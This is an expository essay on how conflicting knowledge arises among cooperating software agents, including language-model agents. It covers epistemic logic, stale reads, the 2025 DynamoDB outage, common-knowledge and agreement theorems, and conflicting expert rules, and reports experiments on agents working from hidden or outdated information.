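# Conflicting knowledge among cooperating software agents: how it arises and why it threatens joint behaviour and verification

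## What agents, knowledge and conflict mean

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, decides for itself what to do, and acts. Organisations often run several agents together because no single program has all the data or skills a job needs. Each agent works from its own store of information, and two stores can contain statements that cannot both be true. Computer scientists call this a knowledge conflict and have studied it since the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. It also occurs in today's teams of language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions and call tools.

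A hypothetical warehouse has two agents. The stock agent tracks what is on the shelves, and the sales agent accepts orders. Both aim to get every order filled. The stock agent's records show 40 units of a product, while the sales agent's show 100. A customer asks for 60. The sales agent accepts the order, but the stock agent cannot ship it. Neither program has a bug in the usual sense, since each did the right thing given its own records.

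*Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems* (Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues, 2014) adds two points to the definition of an agent. An agent in a group has only a local view, meaning the part of the world that it can observe or has heard about from others. It also cannot do the group's work alone, or at least not as well or as efficiently. The sales agent never sees the shelf, so it has to rely on some figure for the stock.

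A knowledge base is the store of information an agent reasons from. Levesque and Lakemeyer (2022), in *The Logic of Knowledge Bases (Second Edition)*, describe it as a body of explicitly represented knowledge that a system reasons over to decide how to act. It can hold facts ("40 units on hand"), rules ("refuse any order larger than the stock on hand") and probabilities ("one delivery in ten comes late"). A language-model agent has no such organized store. It works from the text it is given, what its tools return and what the model learned in training. Its information can still conflict with another agent's.

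Khalil and colleagues distinguish agents that approach the same goal from different perspectives from agents whose goals are interdependent. In the warehouse as described, the agents share a goal. If the sales agent instead pursued revenue and the stock agent pursued low storage costs, their goals would be different but interdependent, because neither could do well without the other. The disagreement over 40 and 100 causes harm in both cases, because one agent makes commitments that the other has to fulfil.

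### Knowledge and belief

Strictly speaking, the two agents cannot both *know* what their records contain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (revised January 2026), Jonathan Ichikawa and Matthias Steup report that most epistemologists think nobody can know something false. People do use the word more loosely, and many would say they "knew" that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US election, until she lost. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from such usage that "knows" does not require truth, but most of the field treats these sentences as exaggeration.

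Logicians build the same distinction into their notation. In van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, the formula $K_a p$ means that agent *a* knows *p*, and $B_a p$ means that *a* believes *p*. The standard logic of knowledge contains an axiom called T:

$$K_a p \rightarrow p$$

Whatever an agent knows is true, so two agents can never know contradictory things. If the stock agent knew that there were exactly 40 units and the sales agent knew that there were 100, both would have to be true, which is impossible.

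For belief, logicians usually drop T and put a weaker axiom, D, in its place:

$$\neg B_a \bot$$

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so D requires only that an agent not believe one. The subscript means that D applies to one agent at a time. D therefore allows the stock agent to believe *p* while the sales agent believes the opposite, since each agent's own beliefs are consistent.

According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, an agent believes whatever holds in every situation it considers possible. The stock agent considers only situations with 40 units possible, and the sales agent only situations with 100. They conflict because these two sets of situations have no member in common. A purchasing agent with no recent count might consider anything from 0 to 200 units possible. It has less information than the other two but conflicts with neither. If all three had knowledge in the strict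 sense, the real situation would belong to every agent's set, so the sets would overlap.

"Conflicting knowledge" means conflicting beliefs or rules. The phrase has stuck because a knowledge base holds whatever a builder, a sensor or another agent put into it, true or not. An agent's belief is whatever its program treats as true when it decides, and the word does not imply that the agent has a mind. A knowledge conflict is a state in which the beliefs or rules of two or more agents cannot all be correct together. At least one of them must be wrong, but the conflict does not show which, and more than one may be.

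Conflict is harder to define when agents express their knowledge as probabilities. Two agents plainly conflict if one gives an event a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, but whether they conflict is much less obvious if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. Anyone who wants to detect such conflicts has to decide how large a difference counts.

### Conflicts that are not about knowledge

Agents can agree on every fact and still conflict. *Conflicting agents* (Tessier, Chaudron and Müller, 2002) separates conflicting beliefs from conflicting goals, and the warehouse example shows why this is sensible. Even if both agents have the correct figure of 40, the stock agent may aim to hold back 20 units for emergencies while the sales agent aims to sell all 40. Both may need the only forklift at nine o'clock, which is a conflict over a resource. Or both may detect that stock is low and each order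 60 more units, so that 120 arrive. Correcting records would not help in any of these cases, because no record is false.

Homola and Patkos (2014), in *Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments*, offer a finer classification. "AmI" is ambient intelligence, meaning homes, offices and other spaces full of sensors and small computers that adapt to the people in them. They assume that each agent has a knowledge base, a set of goals, plans for reaching them (or the ability to make plans), and some means of communicating. A conflict can then occur in five types of knowledge, which they arrange on four levels from low to high:

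1. Sensory input. Readings disagree, either from similar sensors or from different sensors whose outputs cannot occur together.
2. Context, together with domain and background knowledge. In a contextual conflict, agents in the same situation have incompatible models of it, for instance about where the user is. Domain and background knowledge is the more lasting information that an agent needs for its job.
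3. Goals. The agents' models of the world are compatible, but their goals are not.
4. Actions. Models and goals are both compatible, yet the agents choose courses of action that clash.

A longer survey by Homola, Patkos and colleagues (2015), *Resolving conflicts in knowledge for ambient intelligence*, gives examples. For a calendar agent, the fact that Monday follows Sunday is domain knowledge, while today's date is context. Conflicts in domain knowledge should be rarer than conflicts in context, but the agent treats domain knowledge as fixed, so its creator may have to redesign the knowledge base to remove them. Two instructions, one to heat a living room to 20°C and the other to heat it to 23°C, create a goal conflict. In the survey's example of an action conflict, a user leaves the stove on and goes to take a shower. Two agents both aim to make the stove safe, but one decides to alert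 the user and the other to call for outside help. These actions don't contradict each other, but one of them is redundant, so "conflict" covers wasted effort as well as contradiction.

Under this scheme, the disagreement over 40 and 100 units is contextual. It could have begun at a lower level, with a faulty scanner, and it appears at a higher level when one agent accepts an order that the other cannot fill. Homola and Patkos conjecture that resolving conflicts at a lower level can reduce conflicts at higher levels and may even prevent them. For example, if two agents first agree on where the user is, they are less likely to form incompatible goals and plans.

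The conjecture is plausible, but Homola and Patkos support it with an example, not an experiment. Their own definitions also limit it. They count incompatible goals as a goal conflict only where the agents' models of the world are compatible, since it is natural to have different goals in different situations. Resolving a contextual conflict can therefore expose a goal conflict that the scheme did not count before. Two agents that disagree about the temperature of the living room, and also about what it should be, will still disagree about the target temperature after someone replaces the thermometer. The conjecture is best read as advice to check the facts before negotiating over goals, because some of the apparent disputes will disappear.

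### Verification and validation

Verification checks that engineers have built a system correctly, meaning that it is consistent, complete and meets its specification. Validation, which is easily confused with verification, checks that the system's results are right for its purpose in the world. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, cite the usual shorthand, which contrasts building the system right with building the right system. The current standard from IEEE (2024), the engineers' professional association, makes much the same distinction, linking verification to conformity to requirements and validation to intended use and user needs.

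NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Suppose the warehouse specification includes the line "the sales agent shall refuse any order larger than the stock figure in its knowledge base". To verify this requirement, a tester enters a figure of 40, sends an order for 41, and checks whether the agent refuses it. To validate the system, the warehouse might run both agents for a month and count how many customers with a confirmed order received their goods. A sales agent with the wrong stock figure in its knowledge base can pass the tester's check every time, yet customers with confirmed orders may still not receive their goods.

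Kannan and Salado treat both activities as ways of building knowledge. A test gives an engineer evidence for a belief about whether the system meets a requirement. On their account, if a set of requirements is inconsistent, no system can satisfy all of them, so no test can confirm that one does. If user needs contradict each other, every set of requirements, however absurd, formally counts as adequate to those needs, because anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic.

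Their theorems concern requirements and needs, not the beliefs of software agents, but conflicting beliefs can easily lead to conflicting requirements. Suppose the specification requires the sales agent to accept exactly those orders that the company's stock records cover, and one record shows 40 units while another shows 100. The agent must then both accept and refuse an order for 60.

### Why anyone should look for conflicts

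*Identifying Conflicting Probabilistic Knowledge in Multiple Knowledge Base Systems* (O'Leary, 1999) gives the fullest early statement of why conflicts matter. It concerns systems in which several human experts' probability judgments became the knowledge of separate agents. O'Leary found very little earlier work on detecting conflicts. Prospector, a well-known expert system for mineral exploration, reported an inconsistency when it found two rules with the same conditions and conclusions but different strengths, and the knowledge engineer then had to talk to the experts. But Prospector was not a multi-agent system, so these were not conflicts between agents.

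O'Leary gives four reasons to look for such conflicts. One is that a system that combines conflicting judgments is unlikely to behave sensibly. O'Leary's example is averaging the assessments of surgeons and chemotherapists. If one specialist would operate and the other would prescribe drugs, neither is recommending half of each treatment. The warehouse agents could likewise settle on 70 units, a figure that neither record supports, and the order for 60 would go through as before.

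Conflict may also be a sign of wider errors in the system's specification, because someone who misused or misinterpreted information once may have done so elsewhere. If the sales agent's 100 includes goods that the company has ordered but not received, its figures for other products are probably too high as well. This inference is weaker than the one about senseless behaviour, because a conflict need not come from a mistake in construction. O'Leary allows that two experts may belong to different schools of thought, in which case each knowledge base can accurately record what its expert thinks.

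Conflicting knowledge also causes problems in verification and validation. A common way to test an expert system is to compare its answers with those of human experts. Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 1, another gives it 0, and the system uses the average, 0.5. The system then disagrees with both experts, and the testers cannot count either comparison as a pass. O'Leary expects the mismatch to appear at such extreme points.

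The last reason is practical. A system that contains conflicts needs some way to handle them, which it can't do until they are noticed. It might let users or developers choose which probabilities to apply, or, if it has information about the experts, it might pick the judgment of the more expert one. O'Leary argues for all four reasons without measuring any of them, and suitably qualifies the claims with "likely" and "may".

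Fifteen years later, Khalil and colleagues applied O'Leary's points about senseless behaviour, misspecification and testing to multi-agent decision support systems, in which agents gather information and generate options for a human decision-maker. They kept most of the wording but replaced "probability judgments" with "judgments", which extends the argument to beliefs of any kind. Their list of reasons omits the need for a way to handle differences, although most of their paper is about handling them. They review techniques for negotiation between the agents, mediation by a third party, and arbitration, where the agents must accept the third party's decision.

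Khalil and colleagues also say more than O'Leary about where conflicts come from, citing four sources listed by Nycz. Two are struggles over control, one over who may have knowledge about a resource and the other over who should manage the knowledge the system has accumulated. The third is a difference in beliefs, which may come from the environment a system works in or the algorithms it uses. The fourth is the need to join parts that structure or represent their knowledge differently. Khalil and colleagues add that agents trying to coordinate can come into conflict even without rivalry or design errors, because they lack an updated and complete view of their environment and of one another.

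## Incomplete and outdated views of the environment

An agent's view of its environment is incomplete if the agent has never observed some part of the environment, and outdated if a part it did observe has since changed.

### How partial observation leads to conflict

At any moment the world is in some state $x$. Agent $i$ sees only an observation $\Omega_i(x)$, which depends on the state but usually leaves much of it out. If two states $x$ and $x'$ give the agent the same observation, so that $\Omega_i(x) = \Omega_i(x')$, the agent cannot distinguish them.

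Suppose the warehouse held 100 units on Monday, and on Tuesday a leaking pipe ruined 60 of them. The stock agent gets its figure from a scanner on the shelf, so it observes 40. The sales agent sees only deliveries and orders, so the leak doesn't change what it observes on Tuesday.

The sales agent only lacks information, so there is no conflict yet. A conflict arises when an order for 60 comes in and the sales agent's program assumes by default that nothing has changed since the last delivery. Because of this default, the sales agent wrongly believes that there are 100 units, while the stock agent believes that there are 40.

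### The observation-aliasing theorem

It is natural to hope that a cleverer agent would avoid the mistake. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, works out exactly when that is possible. For each state $x$, let $C(x)$ be the set of actions that are valid in that state, where validity can depend on anything that matters to the task, such as stock, budgets or permissions. A policy is a rule $\pi$ that picks an action for each observation. The observation-aliasing theorem states that a policy whose action is valid in every state exists if and only if, for every observation $y$,

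$$\bigcap_{x \in \Omega^{-1}(y)} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

Here $\Omega^{-1}(y)$ is the set of all states that could have produced the observation $y$. For each observation, these states must have at least one valid action in common.

To prove this, suppose an always-valid policy $\pi$ exists. Its action $\pi(y)$ must be valid in every state $x$ that produces $y$, so it belongs to every corresponding set $C(x)$, and the intersection of those sets is not empty. Conversely, if the intersection for each observation contains an action, choosing one such action per observation gives an always-valid policy.

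Suppose the company wants the sales agent to accept every order it can fill and refuse every other. For an order of 60, accepting is valid only if there are 100 units, and refusing is valid only if there are 40. The sales agent observes the same thing in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. For an order of 30, accepting is valid either way, so the agent's ignorance does no harm. The problem also disappears if the company allows a third action, such as holding the order until someone has counted the shelf. Adding a safe action like this is often the easiest remedy, though customers have to wait.

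As Heng acknowledges, the idea is old. Reinforcement learning researchers call it perceptual aliasing, and similar arguments are standard in distributed computing. But the theorem usefully separates two reasons an agent might fail. It may reason badly about the information it has, or it may lack information it needs to guarantee success, however well it reasons.

Choosing at random helps very little. Take $k$ states that produce the same observation, where no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent's choice then has the same probabilities in all $k$ states, because the agent sees the same thing in each. Let $p_i$ be the probability that it picks an action valid in state $i$. No action counts towards two of these probabilities, so

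$$p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k \leq 1$$

and at least one of them is no greater than $1/k$. With ten look-alike states, an agent can guarantee a success rate of at most 10%. Extra information raises the limit, but slowly. A hint of $b$ bits allows at most $1/\lceil k/2^b \rceil$, so with ten states one bit raises the guarantee to 20%, and certainty takes four bits.

These are worst-case figures. If leaks are rare, a sales agent that always assumes there was no leak will nearly always be right. This is presumably why designers build in such defaults, and it also means the resulting conflicts can go unnoticed for a long time.

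The theorem has a corollary for teams of agents that make their own observations and then exchange messages without looking at the world again. Each first-round message depends only on the sender's observation, and each later message depends only on that observation and the messages from earlier rounds. The whole conversation therefore depends only on the agents' initial observations. If two states give every agent the same observation, they lead to the same conversation and the same decision, however long the agents debate or review each other's work. Randomness can change which answer the team gives, but it can't help the team tell the two states apart.

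The corollary doesn't cover the leak as described, because the stock agent observed the right count and could have sent it. Failing to pass on the deciding fact is a separate problem, which arises in reporting. The corollary would apply if the scanner had failed too, because then neither agent would have any observation that depended on the leak, and exchanging messages could not give them one.

### An experiment with a hidden event

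Heng tested this with a language model, gpt-6-sol. In each task, the model read a log of 60 events in which three teams made, reversed and restored changes to one shared setting, and then had to name the version currently in force. The last event could be any of three operations, each of which left a different version in force. The model could see that event in 40 tasks. In another 40 it was blacked out, so the text was the same whichever operation had happened, and a guess had a one-in-three chance of being right.

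| Set-up | Correct, event visible | Correct, event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 40, 40, 40 | 12, 17, 14 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 | 13 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 40 | 13 (of 39) |
| Query tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 | 13 |
| Query tool that can read any event | 40 | 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 | 40 |

None of the low scores is significantly above chance. When the event was hidden, the model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, not far from the true odds.

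The theorem already implied that scores would stay near a third when the event was hidden. The experiment also showed that the tasks were otherwise easy, since the same model solved all of them when it could see the event, and that the usual ways of improving an answer made no detectable difference. Heng built the gaps into the tasks, so the experiment does not measure how often agents face such gaps in practice.

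In a companion study with 80 new tasks, Heng ran two models from another company, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both solved all 80 when told the current version. Without that fact, Opus solved 13 to 21 and Haiku 0 to 6, depending on the set-up. Random guessing would solve about 27. Haiku did worse than that because in 76 of the 80 tasks it named the version in force before the hidden event, as if the event had changed nothing. Any teammate that had seen the event would have disagreed with Haiku. By default, the sales agent also assumes that nothing has changed when it reasons about the leak.

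### Stale reads

An agent can also go wrong with information that was correct when it arrived. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a definition for language-model agents. An agent's context is the text that the model receives before each step, including the results of earlier tool calls. Suppose that at step $i$ the agent reads a resource $R$, such as a file, and the result $o_i$ enters its context. At a later step $j$, the observation is stale if it is still in the context but

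$$o_i \neq \mathrm{read}_j(R)$$

meaning that the agent would get something different if it read the resource again. A stale read is a decision based on such an observation. In their example, an agent working on a shop's software reads that free shipping starts at 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no, although the file now implies yes.

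The aliasing theorem also applies here, because until the agent looks again, its view is the same whether or not the file has changed. The remedy is more obvious than for a fact that no agent can observe, since the agent need only reread the file. But every check takes time, and the file can change again after the last check and before the agent acts.

A long outage at Amazon in October 2025 began in that interval. DynamoDB is an Amazon database service on which many of the company's other services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, automated components keep the DNS records up to date. A Planner regularly draws up a new plan, which lists the load balancers that should receive traffic. Three Enactors, running independently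 in different locations so that one failure can't stop them all, apply the plans. None of this involves a language model, but the Enactors are agents with a shared goal in the sense used here. The failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan last applied, which was true. It then began updating DynamoDB's addresses one endpoint at a time, but ran into unusually long delays.
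2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor took one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached the main endpoint for the region and applied its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result of that check was out of date.
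5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. That removed every address for the endpoint.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, programs that looked up DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region got no address. The deletion had also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. on October 20, but other services were affected until that afternoon.

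For a short time, the two Enactors acted on conflicting information about which plan was the latest. The first had worked as its designers intended, given the result of its check. AWS used transactions to ensure that each endpoint received one complete plan, even when several Enactors tried to update it at once, but that plan could still be out of date.

Database designers have a standard remedy, optimistic concurrency control. An agent records the version of everything its action depends on. When it is ready to write, the system checks those versions and, if none has changed, applies the write, all in one indivisible step. Heng shows that if every write follows this procedure, the outcome is the same as if the agents had taken turns. It is hard to identify everything a language-model agent's action depended on, because the list has to include every item in its context that influenced the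 decision, such as a price quote from five turns earlier.

Heng tested the remedy on a benchmark in which an agent provides technical support to a simulated telephone customer. Heng changed a fact in the carrier's records after the agent had read it but before the agent acted. With ordinary checks, which covered only whether each action was currently allowed, the agent acted on the old information in all 10 episodes, and the benchmark's grader gave all ten full marks. When the surrounding software also checked that what the agent had read was still current, the agent did this in none of 10 episodes. In other episodes, Heng undid a change the agent had already made, without telling the agent. With the ordinary checks, the agent treated the job as finished and scored an average of 0.07 out of 1. When the software sent it a single notice, the agent redid the change in all 15 episodes.

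These failures were introduced deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are. Agents also don't always miss a change, since in two of the other tasks the agent reread the altered fact without being prompted.

### Language-model agents and outdated context

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment on stale context, with 40 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Before the agent started, they altered a fact in one or more of the documents. As soon as the agent had read an altered sentence, they restored the correct text in the file, while the outdated text remained in the agent's context.

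With no correction, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the files never changed. An alert that a file had changed raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. Making the agents look at the changes before answering raised the scores to 36, 31 and 38. Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, tracks where each observation came from and updates or removes it when the source changes. With Concord, all three models answered every question correctly.

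The alert result is the most troubling because it casts doubt on whether agents can keep each other informed by announcing their changes. Even with the warning, the models got between 9 and 17 questions wrong. The test is severe, since every task contained a change at the worst possible moment. However, the questions come from a public collection based on Wikipedia, so the models may have answered some of them from training, which would make the uncorrected scores too high.

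Even an agent that has received new information may not revise its earlier beliefs. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a later fact invalidates an earlier one without mentioning it. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they have broken a leg. An assistant that then plans a week of bicycle commutes has failed to update its belief about how the user travels. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each with three questions. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, another assumes that it does, and the third is an ordinary request that the new fact should affect.

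The best system tested in May 2026 got 55.2% right overall. The systems tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so the exact figure is probably out of date. The type of error matters more here, because models often found the newer evidence and then failed to act on it. Two agents with identical records could therefore still conflict if only one of them works out what the broken leg implies.

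*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a team of agents to store information. Agents that share one memory can overwrite each other's entries or read old versions, while separate memories diverge unless the agents synchronize them. Hardware designers face the same choice with processors, and they have precise rules for when one processor's changes must become visible to the others. In March 2026 Yu and colleagues found no equivalent rules for language-model agents. Heng's version check, published in November, supplies one that applies when an agent writes, but the agent can still reason with old information until then.

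### Why messages do not fully cure this

Most of the conflicts described so far would be short if the stock agent reported every change to the sales agent. But messages take time and can get lost, and the sender may not know whether one has arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that this uncertainty prevents the agents from gaining common knowledge of a change, in which both know of it, both know that the other knows, and so on without end.

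They distinguish several levels of group knowledge. Let $E\varphi$ mean that everyone in the group knows the fact $\varphi$. Then $E^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge, written $C\varphi$, if this holds at every level:

$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

The higher levels of knowledge affect what agents can work out. In a classic puzzle, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father keeps asking whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, yet they will answer no however often he asks. If he first announces to both of them that at least one is muddy, they still answer no the first time. But Alice can then reason that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and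 said yes, so hers must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer yes the second time. The announcement gave them no new information about the mud, but Alice learned from it that Bob knew at least one of them was muddy, which she would not have learned if their father had told each child privately.

Some tasks require every level of knowledge about what others know. In the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan in advance, neither will attack without being sure that the other will too, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. The confirmation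 arrives too, but B doesn't know that, and B realizes that A won't attack without receiving it. A therefore has to confirm the confirmation, and the exchange never ends because each new message needs its own confirmation.

Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of delivered messages is enough for a joint attack. With no messages delivered, B doesn't know of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Now assume that $k$ messages are not enough, and suppose that $k+1$ were. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must attack whether or not it arrives. The last message therefore makes no difference, so $k$ messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. The generals therefore never attack, even if every message gets through.

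Halpern and Moses show that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also show that in any system where communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. Roughly, communication is not guaranteed if messages may always stop arriving from some point on, and an agent that hears nothing can't rule out that none of its own messages arrived. In such a system, agents that share a clock can have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but they can't make a stock count common knowledge by sending it to each other.

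Suppose a company changes the product codes in its warehouse, and two software agents must switch to the new codes at the same moment because an order written in one set and read in the other would send out the wrong goods. If the connection between the agents is unreliable, no exchange of confirmations can make each certain that the other will switch at the agreed moment.

The theorem has limited reach because most cooperation doesn't require both certainty and simultaneity. The sales agent only has to know the count to refuse the order for 60, and one delivered message is enough. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of common knowledge that many real systems can attain, suited to actions that agents complete eventually or within a fixed time of each other. In a system where all knowledge comes from one common memory, whatever any agent knows is common knowledge. Language-model agents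 don't get the full benefit, because each copies what it reads into its own context, where the copy can become outdated.

### What must fail for disagreement to persist

Ideally rational agents can no longer disagree once they have common knowledge of each other's opinions. Aumann proved this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) for two people who start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either receives any private information. After each learns something, their new probabilities for an event, called posteriors, must be equal if they are common knowledge.

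If the posteriors are common knowledge, there is a set of states $M$ that both agents commonly know to contain the true state, and throughout $M$ the first agent's posterior is $p$ and the second's is $q$. The first agent's possible observations divide $M$ into pieces. The event has probability $p$ given each piece, so it has probability $p$ given $M$ as a whole. The same argument with the second agent's observations gives $q$. Since the agents share a prior, the event has only one probability given $M$, so $p = q$.

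Two agents can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. Suppose a lost pallet is equally likely to be in any of four bays, and bays 1 and 4 are refrigerated. The stock agent learns whether the pallet is in bays 1 and 2 or in bays 3 and 4. The sales agent learns only whether it is in bay 4. If the pallet is in bay 1, the stock agent gives a probability of 1/2 that it is refrigerated, and the sales agent, having ruled out only bay 4, gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, so both know that they disagree. But the sales agent thinks the pallet may be in bay 3. In that case the stock agent could not rule out bay 4 and would not know the sales agent's estimate, so the estimates are not common knowledge.

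Suppose the agents now announce their figures over a reliable channel. The sales agent's 1/3 makes it public that the pallet is not in bay 4. If the pallet were in bay 3, the stock agent would now be certain of that and would change its figure to 0. Instead it repeats 1/2, which rules out bay 3. The sales agent is left with bays 1 and 2 and also moves to 1/2, so the two agents agree after exchanging only probabilities.

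Read backwards, the theorem is a checklist for diagnosing disagreement. If two agents go on giving different probabilities, at least one of its conditions has failed:

- The agents may not have started from the same prior. Different builders, prompts or training data could all cause this.
- Their probabilities may not be common knowledge, because messages are unreliable or because the agents never report probabilities at all.
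- At least one agent may not be updating correctly on what it has learned. The theorem takes perfect updating for granted, and the models in Chao and colleagues' benchmark plainly fell short of it.
- At least one agent may be treating a false observation as true. In Aumann's setting an agent can learn too little but never anything wrong, and a stale read breaks that condition.

I expect several of these conditions to fail at once for software agents, so the theorem poorly predicts how real teams behave. Two agents can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a bad prior.

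### When agents' views settle

Dung, Hanh and Thang show in *Stabilization of Cooperative Information Agents in Unpredictable Environment* that agents which keep exchanging information can fail to correct their mistakes even after the environment stops changing. This can happen under generous assumptions. The agents are honest and hide nothing, at least one agent notices each change immediately, messages arrive instantly, and each agent keeps sending the others what they need. Each agent uses rules to draw conclusions from what it has sensed and what others have sent.

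One standard of correctness is a hypothetical "superagent" that senses everything any agent can sense and has every agent's rules. A system stabilizes if, after the last change in the environment, the agents' conclusions come to match the superagent's and then stop changing.

In one of their examples, two agents sustain each other's false beliefs. In warehouse terms, the stock agent expects a delivery if the supplier has confirmed it, or if the sales agent lists the product as available and the supply contract is in force. The sales agent lists the product as available if it is in the catalogue and the stock agent expects a delivery. The supplier confirms, so the stock agent expects a delivery and the sales agent lists the product. Then the supplier cancels. The stock agent notices immediately, but still expects a delivery because the product is listed and the contract is in force. The sales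 agent keeps the listing because the stock agent still expects a delivery. More messages between them only repeat the error. The superagent would drop both conclusions because, without the supplier's confirmation, each depends on the other.

Dung and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if every chain of dependence among the exchanged conclusions is finite and free of circles, and each conclusion has only finitely many rules supporting it. Every individual statement then settles on the value the superagent would give it.

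The agents as a whole may still never settle. This can happen in RIP, an internet protocol in which each router sends its neighbours its distance to every destination. Suppose router 1 can reach router 5 only through router 4, in two steps, and the link between routers 4 and 5 fails. Router 1 still reports a distance of two, so router 4 concludes that it can reach router 5 through router 1 in three. Router 1 then raises its own distance to four, router 4 raises its distance to five, and the distances keep increasing without end. Each particular claim, such as "the distance is four", eventually becomes false for good, as the theorem guarantees, but a new false claim always replaces it.

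Full stabilization follows if the exchange also depends on only finitely many conclusions. Deployed versions of RIP meet this requirement by treating a distance of 16 as unreachable, which stops the count.

The theorems apply only after the last change in the environment, and they give no time limit. A warehouse that receives orders all day may never have a last change, and the agents cannot recognize one if it comes. The sales agent still has to answer the customer with whatever figure it holds then.

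## Misspecified knowledge

Agents can conflict before they have observed anything. Their builders may take rules from experts who disagree, use one term in two senses, or update some copies of a program but not others. Users may give language-model agents instructions that leave out something both agents need. Better observation doesn't correct these errors. If the sales agent's program counts goods on order as stock, the agent will get the same wrong answer when it checks the records again.

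### Rules from different sources

In the 1980s, builders of expert systems usually took their rules from a single specialist. Some drew on several, and kept each specialist's rules in a separate knowledge base. O'Leary (1997), in *Validation of Computational Models Based on Multiple Heterogeneous Knowledge Sources*, describes three ways in which the rules of two such knowledge bases can conflict. The warehouse agents could have all three:

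| Conflict | One knowledge base | The other | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | If *a* then *b* | If *a* then not *b* | If payment is late, ship the order; if payment is late, don't ship it |
| Indirect | If *a* then *b* | If *a* then *c* | If a pallet is damaged, return it to the supplier; if a pallet is damaged, sell it at a discount |
| Subsumed | If *a* then *b*, then *c* | If *a* then *c* | Perishable goods need refrigeration, and refrigerated goods go in bay 1; perishable goods go in bay 1 |

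Even a direct conflict produces a contradiction only when *a* is true. In classical logic, the two rules together imply just that *a* is false:

$$(a \rightarrow b) \wedge (a \rightarrow \neg b) \Rightarrow \neg a$$

The warehouse can run for years with both rules about late payment and have no trouble until a customer pays late.

An indirect conflict also requires that *b* and *c* cannot both hold. The warehouse can't both return a pallet and sell it. But it can photograph a damaged pallet and then return it, and a pair of rules requiring those two actions has the same form. A program that compares only the form of the rules will therefore flag harmless pairs along with real conflicts. To separate them, it needs the fact that *b* excludes *c*, which may be so obvious to people that nobody wrote it into either knowledge base.

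The program doesn't need to be told that fact when both rules set a variable that can have only one value. *Consensus Knowledge Acquisition* (Trice and Davis, 1989) gives the example of two wine experts, one of whom would serve white wine with turkey and the other rosé. Their rules conflict if the system has to pick one color.

Subsumed conflicts are the mildest, because both knowledge bases reach the same conclusion and differ only in the steps they take. But their conclusions can diverge after an update. Suppose the warehouse moves its refrigerated goods to bay 4. Someone updates the rule about refrigerated goods in one knowledge base, but the other has no such rule, so its agent keeps sending yogurt to bay 1.

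Rules with identical wording can also conflict, for example when they differ in strength, a number for how strongly a rule's condition supports its conclusion. Prospector, the mineral exploration system, flagged such differences. One geologist might treat a certain mineral as good evidence of an ore deposit, and another as weak evidence. *Extracting Useful Advice from Conflicting Expertise* (Reboh, 1983) describes a method for Prospector that finds where the experts disagree, traces the disagreement to its source, and helps the user decide which opinion to follow.

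It is worth tracing the source of a conflict because experts who reach different conclusions may disagree on very little. Trice and Davis argue that different conclusions can be just a symptom of differences in reasoning, vocabulary or assumptions, and may disappear once the experts reconcile those.

### One term with two meanings

An ontology is an agent's vocabulary and the meaning of each term in it. O'Leary's three kinds of rule conflict assume that both knowledge bases share an ontology. If they don't, a conflict may be only apparent. For example, if one agent uses "stock" to mean goods on the shelf and the other also counts goods on order, stock figures of 40 and 100 can both be correct. The agents can still do damage, because each will misread the other's figure.

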